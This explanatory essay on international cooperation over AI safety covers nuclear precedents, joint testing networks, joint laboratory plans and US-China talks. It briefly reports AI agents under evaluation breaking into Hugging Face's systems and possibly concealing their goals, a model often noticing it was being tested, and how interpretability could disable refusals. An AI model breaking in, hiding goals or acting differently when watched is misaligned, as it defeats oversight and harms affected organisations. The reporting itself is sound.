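In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. A country that leads in a technology can therefore sometimes help itself by giving a safety device to its enemy. The example is most relevant to AI safety methods that are equally simple and separate from the rest of the system, and there may not be many of those.

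The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises his finding that more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. RAND adds that American and Soviet experts already had a history of contact. Without such contact, it was harder to share safety devices with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favour sharing them. American officials also feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had better control over them, which is another example of risk compensation.

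The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is a closer precedent for research on verification. American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare ways of checking a treaty limit on the size of tests. Leaders had signed the treaty in 1974, but it did not come into force until 1990. The experiment helped because both sides could watch a method work before they had to depend on it. For AI, two countries might each measure the computing power used in an agreed training run at the other's data centre.

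Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries could fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory, using certified sensors with a fixed resolution. The country being observed could inspect the aircraft first or supply its own, so both countries knew roughly what a flight could reveal. AI inspectors could work under similar limits. But the United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021, so good technical rules weren't enough to keep the rivals in it.

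Countries collaborated on the International Space Station and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, to pool skills and money. The American and Russian space agencies were able to combine their strengths on the station, a very complex machine. ITER, however, was nine years behind schedule when Bucknall and colleagues wrote, and private companies were on track to overtake it. Its managers expected operations to begin in 2034 and energy-producing reactions about five years later. International collaboration may not have caused the delays, but a shared AI research centre that took as long might open after AGI had arrived.

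In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that after the political opening between the United States and China in the early 1970s, China was a latecomer eager to learn, and the United States was eager to resume contact even though it was far ahead. In 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), an American nonprofit, but experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026. Contacts between specialists can apparently outlast the official programme that supported them, though on a smaller scale.

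### The objection to nuclear comparisons

Most of these cases involve nuclear weapons, and some Chinese scholars think that such comparisons do more harm than good. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the trap of the nuclear analogy"), describe two mistakes in comparing AI with nuclear technology. One is to assume that the two must be alike because each stood out from the other technologies of its time. The other is to treat China and the United States like the Cold War superpowers, although the Chinese and American economies depend on each other and many other countries and organisations also shape AI.

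Su and Jia argue that nuclear weapons and AI differ in ways that matter for control. Nuclear weapons require scarce materials and large facilities, which governments can monitor. AI spreads through open-source software and has uses that nobody can list in advance. A nuclear regulator knows what the danger is but may not know where it is, which Su and Jia call information asymmetry. They describe AI risk as "common ignorance" (共同无知), because neither regulators nor developers can reliably predict what will go wrong or where. They also worry that nuclear comparisons could be self-fulfilling. If countries expect an AI version of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, latecomers may hurry to build powerful systems before the rules shut them out.

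This is a strong argument against copying the nuclear control system, but a weaker one against the narrower lesson of the precedents, that enemies can sometimes share a technique or measurement without giving up their other secrets. Shared ignorance still weakens the comparison with permissive action links, because American and Soviet engineers knew what an unauthorised launch was and what the device had to prevent. Nobody can yet write an equally clear specification for a device that keeps an AGI under control. Rivals therefore have more reason to study the danger together, which makes evaluations more valuable than their risk ratings alone suggest.

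The point about openness also applies less well to the most advanced American models. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two of them, Fable and Mythos. By July, as MacCarthy and Schonander describe, it had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. Almost all of China's models are open source.

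### Capability spillover

Bucknall and colleagues give reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of capability spillover. In this method, people rate or compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce answers that people would rate more highly. If the raters mark down dangerous advice, the model learns to give less of it. If they reward clear answers that follow the user's instructions, the same training also makes the model more useful. RAND notes that developers could use the method to teach a model different values, such as respect for freedom and equality or the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party.

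When this method was new, a joint project on it would have rated badly because it could advance capabilities. By 2026 the method was common knowledge, so rivals could agree on good practice in using it without revealing much. Because the risk of a topic changes over time, governments would need to repeat their assessments.

Spillover can also be less direct. A safety test gives developers a target to train against, and a discovery about how models work may lead to a better design. Sheehan's rule of thumb is that if a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. The principle is sensible, but the numbers are hard to apply. Researchers have no common scale for safety, and a method that halves the number of rude answers may not reduce the risk of loss of control. The rule also leaves out who gains the extra capability,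 which matters because in the race models a small improvement can be dangerous if it mainly helps the follower close the gap.

Secrecy may only delay a discovery that a rival would make anyway. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably find most of what American researchers find, but argues that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if progress speeds up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, however, points out that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligence. Research by one country could make the others' practices safer, so a government that finds joint work too risky could still publish selected safety results.

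### Applying the four risks to interpretability

Interpretability research, which Bucknall and colleagues don't assess, tries to explain how a model produces its output. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, looks for the parts of a model that cause a particular behaviour. If it worked well enough, an inspector might be able to use it to detect deception that a model's answers didn't reveal.

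Partners would first need to agree on what counts as a good explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, proposes several measures, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines one of them, necessity, as the share of a behaviour that disappears when researchers disable the parts they think cause it:

necessity = 1 − (score with those parts disabled ÷ normal score).

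Rival countries could agree on how to measure how much a model's behavior depends on particular parts of the model. They could do this without revealing anything about their own models, so the work would carry about as little risk as a shared protocol. Suppose a model flatters users in 80% of test conversations, but in only 20% once researchers disable certain parts. Those parts have a necessity score of 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. A separate measure, sufficiency, shows how much of the flattery remains when only those parts are working normally.

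Sharing discoveries could advance capabilities more. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that a better understanding of models could lead to more efficient designs and better training. RAND reports that interpretability findings have already inspired more efficient designs in a few cases. The resulting systems were no safer, but they were easier to build for developers with fewer resources, including Chinese companies that can't buy the best chips. For the United States, the risk of helping its rival more than itself is therefore at least moderate, higher than Bucknall and colleagues rated it for any of their four areas.

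The risk of revealing secrets depends on which models the partners study. To examine a model's internal workings, researchers need much deeper access than an ordinary user has, and few companies would give that to a rival. Researchers could avoid this problem by studying open-weight models, which anyone can download, but a method that works on those may not work on the most advanced private models.

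A hostile partner could misuse the results, because someone who can find the parts of a model that make it refuse dangerous requests may also be able to disable them. The partner could also build a flaw into a shared tool that makes it miss certain kinds of deception. Publishing the code and having other teams repeat the work would make sabotage harder, but publication would also spread any technique for removing safeguards.

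Interpretability looks about as risky as infrastructure and evaluations, and somewhat riskier if the rival is mainly short of chips. Rivals could reasonably start with common measures and experiments on open-weight models, and hold back findings that mainly make AI cheaper to build. They can't always tell in advance which findings those will be, so before starting they would have to agree on who reviews the results and what each side may withhold.

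## Shared reports, joint tests and plans for a joint laboratory

Governments that agree on a topic must still decide how much to share. Writing a report together takes only published evidence and experts' time. Testing the same AI model requires them to agree on a method and show each other the results. Building a joint laboratory would require money, computers, staff and many secrets. Groups of governments have written reports and run tests together since 2024, but nobody has built a joint laboratory.

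### Shared reports

Governments at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, asked for a common scientific account of advanced AI. The second edition of the resulting International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026. It summarises research published before December 2025 on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers manage them. More than 30 people wrote it, with guidance from over 100 experts.

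More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India and the European Union, nominated members of an advisory panel. The nominees comment on drafts but don't negotiate the text. The writers decide which comments to accept, and Bengio, as chair, has final responsibility. Governments can therefore support the project without endorsing any particular sentence, but they can't veto one. By contrast, governments approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summary for policymakers line by line.

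Where experts disagree, the report usually describes the disagreement. For example, some economists expect new jobs to make up for those that AI destroys, while others expect large falls in employment and wages. The report gives four scenarios for progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. It makes no policy recommendations, which makes it easier for rivals to support but less useful to a minister who has to make a decision.

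The United States supported the first edition but not the second. Several American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, still reviewed the 2026 draft. China's government is involved, but the list of industry reviewers includes no company from mainland China.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers a narrower subject, what safety researchers should work on next. Singapore's government organised the two meetings behind it. The first, in 2025, had participants from 11 countries, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), and the second took place in May 2026. Both times, the writers started from the International AI Safety Report and other research agendas, then revised the draft over several rounds of comments until it reflected points of broad consensus.

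This procedure mostly leaves out disagreement, so a reader can't tell which proposals the participants dropped or who objected to them. The result shows the proposals that few participants opposed, and these may differ from the ones most participants think are urgent.

The 2026 edition is still more specific than a diplomatic statement. Its priorities for loss of control include tests that work even when a model detects that it is being tested, and ways to check the AI systems that developers now use to supervise other AI. It also adds a fourth research area, helping society withstand failures, because misuse and malfunctions have shown that prevention alone isn't enough. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision), including that people must be able to interrupt them.

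More research won't solve every problem on the list. The contributors observe that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods but need stronger incentives to use them, and a meeting of scientists can't provide those incentives.

The United Nations has the broadest membership and the most formal procedure. The General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The following February it appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to the United Nations. An American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, Newsday reported. The panel nevertheless has two American and two Chinese members. All members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government.

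The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report in July, about three months after it first met. The panel held one three-day session in person and more than 60 meetings online, and relied on contributions from Germany, Japan, Spain and a private fund. The report represents "a broad consensus", but no member has to endorse every point. It lists subjects on which the panel can't yet draw confident conclusions, such as AI's effect on jobs and whether existing governance measures work.

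The panel's mandate excludes military AI. That probably made the panel easier to create, but it also keeps the panel from addressing fear of a rival's military lead, one of the main reasons for racing to develop AI. The rest of its remit is very wide, including farming, languages, child safety and human rights, so the panel can give AGI only part of its attention. Its November brief, which the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises, was about what countries need to benefit from AI.

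In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes a more general difficulty. Governments want scientific advice that takes account of politics, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. Bodies that fail to balance these needs lose their authority. The UN panel has a stronger claim to speak for the world than Bengio's writing team, but is more exposed to disputes between governments.

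All such reports are hard to keep current. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose loss-of-control risks. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI responded in September with a special brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*. The panel found that the incident combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. It blamed neglect of basic cybersecurity, but was more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do.

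The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they define loss of control differently. Bengio and colleagues use the term for an AI system operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The UN panel uses it for an autonomous system that people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop. People did stop the agents in this case, so the incident is much closer to the second definition. Governments that want to agree on a warning threshold would first have to choose between these definitions.

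The three reports also share contributors and sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent reports would be. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the Singapore steering committee. Several other people worked on more than one of the reports, and the UN and Singapore texts both draw on the International AI Safety Report. This overlap saves effort and helps keep the terminology consistent, but an error in one report can easily pass into the others.

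### Joint tests

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) coordinates a network that has tried to move from common descriptions to common measurements. Governments started it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* records that it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

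The members contribute staff, test questions, software and some computing time. They ran three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, mainly to find out whether institutes in different countries could get comparable results from the same model.

In the November 2024 exercise, American, British and Singaporean experts led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model. The tests covered academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether the model made things up when answering questions about a given text. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes how network members recorded their settings, such as limits on answer length, and discussed how differences in method affected the results. They also ran the model on two testing platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, to see how well the two could work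 together.

Such details can change a result completely. If an institute cuts off long answers, a model may fail a problem that it would have solved with more space. The number of attempts matters as well. Suppose a model solves a task 20% of the time and its attempts are independent. An institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 20%. An institute that allows five, and counts the task as solved if any of them works, will report

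1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

Both figures are correct, but a government that compared them without knowing the method might conclude that the model had become much more dangerous. For a hacking test, five attempts may be more realistic, because an attacker can often try again.

The second exercise, in February 2025, examined whether safeguards work equally well across languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on violent crime, other crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

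The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the grading varied with the language and the type of harm. The institutes had people and an AI model judge the answers, and the two did not always agree. They concluded that translators should adapt prompts to the local culture. A literal translation of an English scam message, for instance, might read so strangely in Telugu that a model's refusal would be weak evidence of how it would treat a real one. They also concluded that evaluators should test an AI judge's instructions before relying on it, and that human graders need clearer guidelines.

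The best argument for including many countries in testing is that their testers can catch errors in their own languages. An institute in London can buy translations, but it may not notice that a prompt sounds wrong or that a grader has missed a threat. A larger budget can't easily replace the knowledge of language that Kenya and Singapore can contribute.

The network's third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. The institutes studied leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. The testers took tasks from public benchmarks and used both open and closed models. Because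 agent testing was still so new, they focused more on problems of method than on scores.

Agents are harder to compare than chatbots because their performance depends on their tools, their memory and the number of steps they can take, as well as on the underlying model. The 2026 Singapore Consensus therefore recommends that evaluators report the system's version, the environment, the criteria for success and what they did to bring out the system's full ability. Without these details, two institutes could publish results for the same model after testing what were in effect different systems.

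The network turned some of these lessons into its first best-practice guidance, completed in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The guidance covers how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable, get the best performance out of a model, and keep useful records. Individual members also published advice. Canada's institute recommended being as open as possible about methods but withholding test questions on weapons and hacking, and details of how to defeat safeguards. France's institute recommended starting with quick tests and asking beforehand which decision the result could change.

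The tests have been less relevant to the decisions governments would find hardest. The known exercises relied heavily on public benchmarks and on models that anyone could download, so they revealed few secrets but provided little information about the most capable private systems. The network has no power to delay a release. The United States helped lead the first exercise and remains a member, but it is not listed as a participant in the second or third.

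Agreeing on a method also doesn't help if the method is wrong. Apollo Research, a British testing organisation, concluded that its tests of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 couldn't provide reliable evidence of alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Ten institutes that gave such a model the same test could all get the same misleading result. Some variety in methods is therefore worth keeping, provided each institute records what it did.

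The agents that broke in during the Hugging Face incident were under evaluation at the time, so institutes that test agents together need common rules for containing them as well as for scoring them. The network plans to work next on best practice for agents, and containment would be a sensible place to start.

### China and the network

China doesn't belong to the network. The second exercise included Mandarin and Cantonese, but no institute from mainland China took part. The Carnegie Endowment found that China's counterpart to these institutes did not appear set up to test frontier models, so it might not have much to contribute at first.

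The Chinese government has put more effort into bodies that include developing countries. It voted for the UN panel, and Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said it regretted that anyone had called for a vote. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. It has also taken part in expert work on safety. It nominated a member of the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel, and staff of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus.

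The United States takes almost the opposite position. It belongs to the testing network but voted against the UN panel and didn't back the latest International AI Safety Report. The Singapore meeting brought together researchers and companies from both countries, but its list of contributors includes nobody from an American government body. None of these channels therefore has the full support of both governments.

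China could benefit from the network's work without becoming a member. It could apply the published guidance to its own models and report the settings it used, which would let foreign experts interpret the results without seeing a model's weights. The network could also offer China observer status for exercises on languages or fraud and keep weapons-related tests separate. Observer status would require the members to accept a partner that some of them regard as a threat, and dropping "safety" from the network's name doesn't change that.

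### Proposals for a joint laboratory

Advocates of a joint laboratory often call it a "CERN for AI". European countries founded CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 because none of them could easily afford the largest machines alone. Its convention rules out work for military purposes and requires it to publish its results. People use the comparison for quite different plans.

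In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues suggested an AI Safety Project that would focus on safety research, with a large supply of computing power and access to companies' models by agreement. They expected governments such as those of the United States and Britain to start it with AI companies and civil society groups, and thought membership should eventually become broad.

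The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, wants a laboratory that would also develop advanced AI. Its *Building CERN for AI* (2025) presents the laboratory as a way to make AI more trustworthy and Europe more competitive. Like the 2021 Chinese proposal, it aims for both safety and growth, and a laboratory under commercial pressure might have to choose between them.

The most radical plan is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023. It would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on advanced AI development by anyone else, but companies could still develop AI for narrow purposes. The proposal doesn't address whether governments would accept a moratorium or what rules members would use to enforce it.

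In November 2025 the European Commission launched a much smaller project, a pilot of RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe), which connects researchers, data and computing power across existing institutions. It supports research on AI, including AI safety, and the use of AI in other sciences. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had also compared a €20 billion plan for "AI gigafactories" to CERN, but the gigafactories are large data centres for companies and researchers, with no common research programme.

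| | Purpose | Members | Cost | Control of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Safety Project** | Safety research | A few governments, companies and civil society groups at first, more countries later | No estimate | Findings meant to guide developers everywhere |
| **CERN for AI** (Centre for Future Generations) | Trustworthy advanced AI and European competitiveness | European countries, with close partners | About €30–35 billion over three years | Shared among members, with limits on sensitive work |
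| **MAGIC** | Sole development of advanced AI | Countries that sign the moratorium | No estimate | Tight security, with benefits divided among signatories |
| **RAISE pilot** | AI research and AI for science | Researchers in EU programmes | €107 million | Usually belong to the researchers who produce them |

The European pilot has less money and computing power than the more ambitious plans call for. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing one leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, so the pilot's whole budget probably wouldn't pay for one. Even €35 billion over three years is small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies have announced for data centres. According to the UN panel's preliminary report, the United States accounts for 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China for 15%. A laboratory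 without either country would have to draw on the remaining 10% or buy a lot of new equipment.

Supporters can reply that a safety laboratory doesn't have to outspend companies, because it could study models that others have trained, which costs much less. But it would then depend on companies for access, and Ho and colleagues recognised that companies might refuse in order to protect security or commercial secrets. They also worried that the laboratory might draw safety researchers away from where the most advanced systems are built. They suggested joint appointments so that researchers could work in both places.

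MAGIC would prevent competition by banning it, but its members would need to detect secret training runs, and many of the verification tools for that don't exist yet. The ban would also have to cover the countries that own most of the computers. If China or the United States didn't join, MAGIC would be another competitor and might progress slowly.

It is reasonable to worry that any large international project will be slow. ITER, the experimental fusion reactor, is years behind schedule, and CERN started its Large Hadron Collider about 14 years after approving it. An AI laboratory could move faster because it could rent computers and begin work in existing buildings. The BigScience project, which involved more than 1,000 researchers, took little more than a year to produce BLOOM, a language model trained on a French public supercomputer and released in 2022. BLOOM showed that a loose international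 group can build a large model, but companies soon released better ones, and its openness would be unacceptable for a system with dangerous capabilities.

CERN's physicists can publish everything they learn about a particle, but a laboratory that learned how to build AGI would have to keep some of its results secret, even from some of its members' governments. The more countries it included, the more chances a spy would have to steal a model's weights. The laboratory could set levels of access, with fewer people allowed to see the most sensitive work, but countries that paid for the laboratory and couldn't see its most important work might then question whether to stay.

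The concern about concentration of power applies most strongly to MAGIC, because whoever controlled the only AGI project could gain enormous influence, and a government or group of staff might try to take it over. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson tentatively opposed merging even the Western projects, largely for this reason. Defenders answer that companies already concentrate power, with less public control, and that members of a joint laboratory could check each other through votes and inspections. This reply is partly right, but votes won't help much if one country hosts the computers and can seize them.

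Another answer, which Bengio suggested in 2023, is to divide the work among a network of publicly funded laboratories in different countries. If one fell under the control of a hostile government or an AI system, the others could help defend against it. A network spreads power, but it also gives spies more targets and makes it harder to stop the laboratories from racing each other.

The race models support putting both rivals in the same project, because partners who share the winning system have less to fear from losing. They give much less support to a laboratory that excludes China, which could add a strong competitor or bring American and European capabilities closer to the frontier without reducing Chinese fears. But including China makes the problem of secrets much worse. Building AGI jointly would therefore require a level of trust that the governments have not reached even for joint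 tests.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus calls for secure facilities in which outside experts can evaluate models, and for hardware that would let companies or states prove they are keeping commitments without exposing proprietary information. A joint safety laboratory could start with prototypes of both, which several countries would build and attack at a neutral site. They could begin with open-weight models and decide later whether any of them trusts the facility enough to bring a private one.

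## Research contacts and official talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese experts began regular meetings about AI more than four years before their governments held official talks on it. Most of these meetings are unofficial dialogues, in which scholars and former officials talk without binding their governments. Yaqi Li, a recent graduate in international relations, argues in China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) that policy cooperation broke down after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, while research cooperation intensified. The official talks of 2026 have since made the claim about policy cooperation out of date, and it was always harder to show that research cooperation had intensified.

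### What the researchers have done together

The longest-running channel connects the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, with Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing. It began in October 2019 and has held twelve rounds, with delegations of nearly 40 experts. Its main product is a glossary that gives parallel American and Chinese definitions of AI terms used in national security. The two institutions published it in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026.

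The glossary's shared definitions could prevent a serious misunderstanding over a word like *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", but they don't commit either country to a policy.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are more technical. The Safe AI Forum, an American organisation, has brought leading researchers together five times since October 2023, at Ditchley Park (England), Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. In Beijing in March 2024, participants from both countries agreed on five red lines that AI should not cross, including copying itself autonomously and helping people develop weapons. The Shanghai meeting in July 2025 was about deception by AI systems. Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, both Turing Award winners, attended.

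Li thinks these contacts survived largely because they never depended on governments. Two private funders, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, pay for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. Climate cooperation relied on presidents and their envoys, and it shrank when Trump withdrew support in his first term. Li adds that both countries face the same technical risks, and that many participants know each other from places such as Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. Li also argues that no international body assesses AI risks, but this reason is weaker because the United Nations had already created its scientific panel when Li wrote, and Bengio's group had published its reports.

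This is good evidence that the contacts survived, but not that they grew. Three of the five International Dialogues took place before Trump's return and two afterwards, which is at best a steady pace. The sources that Li cites for the twelve Brookings–Tsinghua rounds date from 2024, before his return. Some activity was new, such as the first Singapore Consensus, with 88 signatories, and a workshop at Fudan University in March 2026 where the Safe AI Forum and Chinese scholars compared their countries' rules for frontier AI. Other work continued earlier projects, such as the report that the Carnegie Endowment and Concordia AI published with an Oxford group in March 2025, after publishing one together in August 2024.

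A count of co-authored safety papers would be a more direct test, but Li does not give one. The joint publications in the essay are policy reports, statements and a glossary, and none reports an experiment by a team from both countries. A proper count would compare similar papers before and after January 2025. It would need to measure joint papers as a share of the field as well as their number, because the number can rise while the share falls if the field is growing. It would also need to separate collaborations between institutions in the two countries from work by Chinese researchers who had moved to the United States.

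These contacts also have limited influence on policy. Li describes American participants and the security analysts who brief Congress as two mostly separate groups, and notes that there is no channel for bringing the glossary into the work of the US standards agency, NIST. Chinese participants are often closer to their government, which gives them more influence at home but makes it harder for foreign colleagues to know whether they are hearing independent views. Li suggests appointing liaisons to each country's standards body, hiring dialogue participants into government and having them brief policymakers. These are modest steps, and the liaisons would give officials shared definitions before they needed them in a crisis.

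### From Geneva to Beijing

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* similarly reports that the American side, led by the White House's National Security Council and the State Department, treated AI as a question of national security and risk, while China saw the talks more as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, as climate talks had done.

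In November 2024, at a summit in Peru, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed not to give AI control over nuclear weapons, Semafor reported. Singer counts Geneva as a failure, but Concordia AI credits it with leading to this accord in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). Both judgements are defensible, because the accord was a real commitment on a catastrophic risk but was much narrower than the technical discussion the Americans had wanted. It also did not rule out using AI elsewhere in a nuclear system, for example to analyse warnings. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the Tsinghua centre, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and would like the two countries to agree on more detailed red lines.

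According to Concordia AI, the two governments then held no formal discussion of AI risks until 2026. Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May that year. China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had a "constructive exchange" on AI and agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue, but it gave no details of the agenda. It did not mention an AI safety pact, which some news aggregators have since reported that the presidents signed. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. China's ambassador had suggested a wider discussion of safety.

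Chinese experts mostly recommended starting small. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, called a sweeping framework unrealistic and proposed exchanges on safety evaluation, simulated AI emergencies, and ways to communicate about incidents. She warned that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also favoured exchanges on testing and incident reports, but only on reciprocal terms. She thought China would not accept a risk framework that the United States had written alone.

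### The September agreement

Bessent had expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks of the May summit, but they took about four months. On 20 September he met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, as part of the two countries' trade consultations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Bessent told reporters that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

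Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments published the results on 25 and 26 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list, whose seventh item is the AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two countries' armed forces separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

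The two versions of the AI item differ in small ways. The White House text, which ChinaTechNews quotes in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to "super intelligence" or "SI", the Trump administration's new name for all AI. The Chinese text uses "AI". China promised the next exchange in November, while the White House promised it by November. These differences matter little in an announcement, but an emergency procedure would need terms that both sides use the same way.

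Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?") retells a near miss that CNN reported two days before the New York talks. In the spring of 2026, an American military intelligence analyst used a chatbot to examine the voyage of a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

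Huxiu suggests that this episode explains why AI got a new mechanism in September. The only evidence for that is the order of the dates. The presidents had already agreed in May to talk about AI, and neither government has connected the ship with the incident channel. The case is still a useful test of what such a channel would need to cover.

### What Shenzhen produced

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. His remarks were the closest either government had come to proposing cooperation on safety research.

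In May, Singer had recommended testing as the starting point, partly because Chinese researchers now had something to contribute. The Shanghai AI Laboratory had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said its results resembled his company's. Singer would let the two sides discuss how to organise red teams (groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave), but not share the prompts they use to extract sensitive data or the specialist biology knowledge that developers feed into some models. These limits fit the four-risk test, which rates evaluations as more likely than written protocols to expose secrets.

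Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during an Asia-Pacific economic summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If Bessent's account is right, the two countries have extended the 2024 accord from nuclear weapons to other military action.

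It is unclear how far they extended it, because Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and later of a "major military operation". The first wording would bar a drone from choosing its own target, while the second might allow it if a person had launched the operation. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's call for the two countries to communicate and coordinate on AI safety risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control, but it doesn't mention a military agreement.

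The ship episode also shows that human involvement guarantees little. People believed the chatbot's report and ordered the operation, and another person stopped it. A rule requiring only that a human decide would have permitted everything that went wrong. The rule would also need to cover what the human checks before deciding.

Neither account mentions a working incident channel or an exchange of testing methods, or states whether the AI dialogue held the separate round promised in the September agreement. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the whole meeting lasted about an hour. The presidents also discussed trade, so if their conversation was meant to be that round, it was short. The known result for AI is therefore one spoken commitment, and the evidence for it so far is an American official's description.

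### What an alert channel needs

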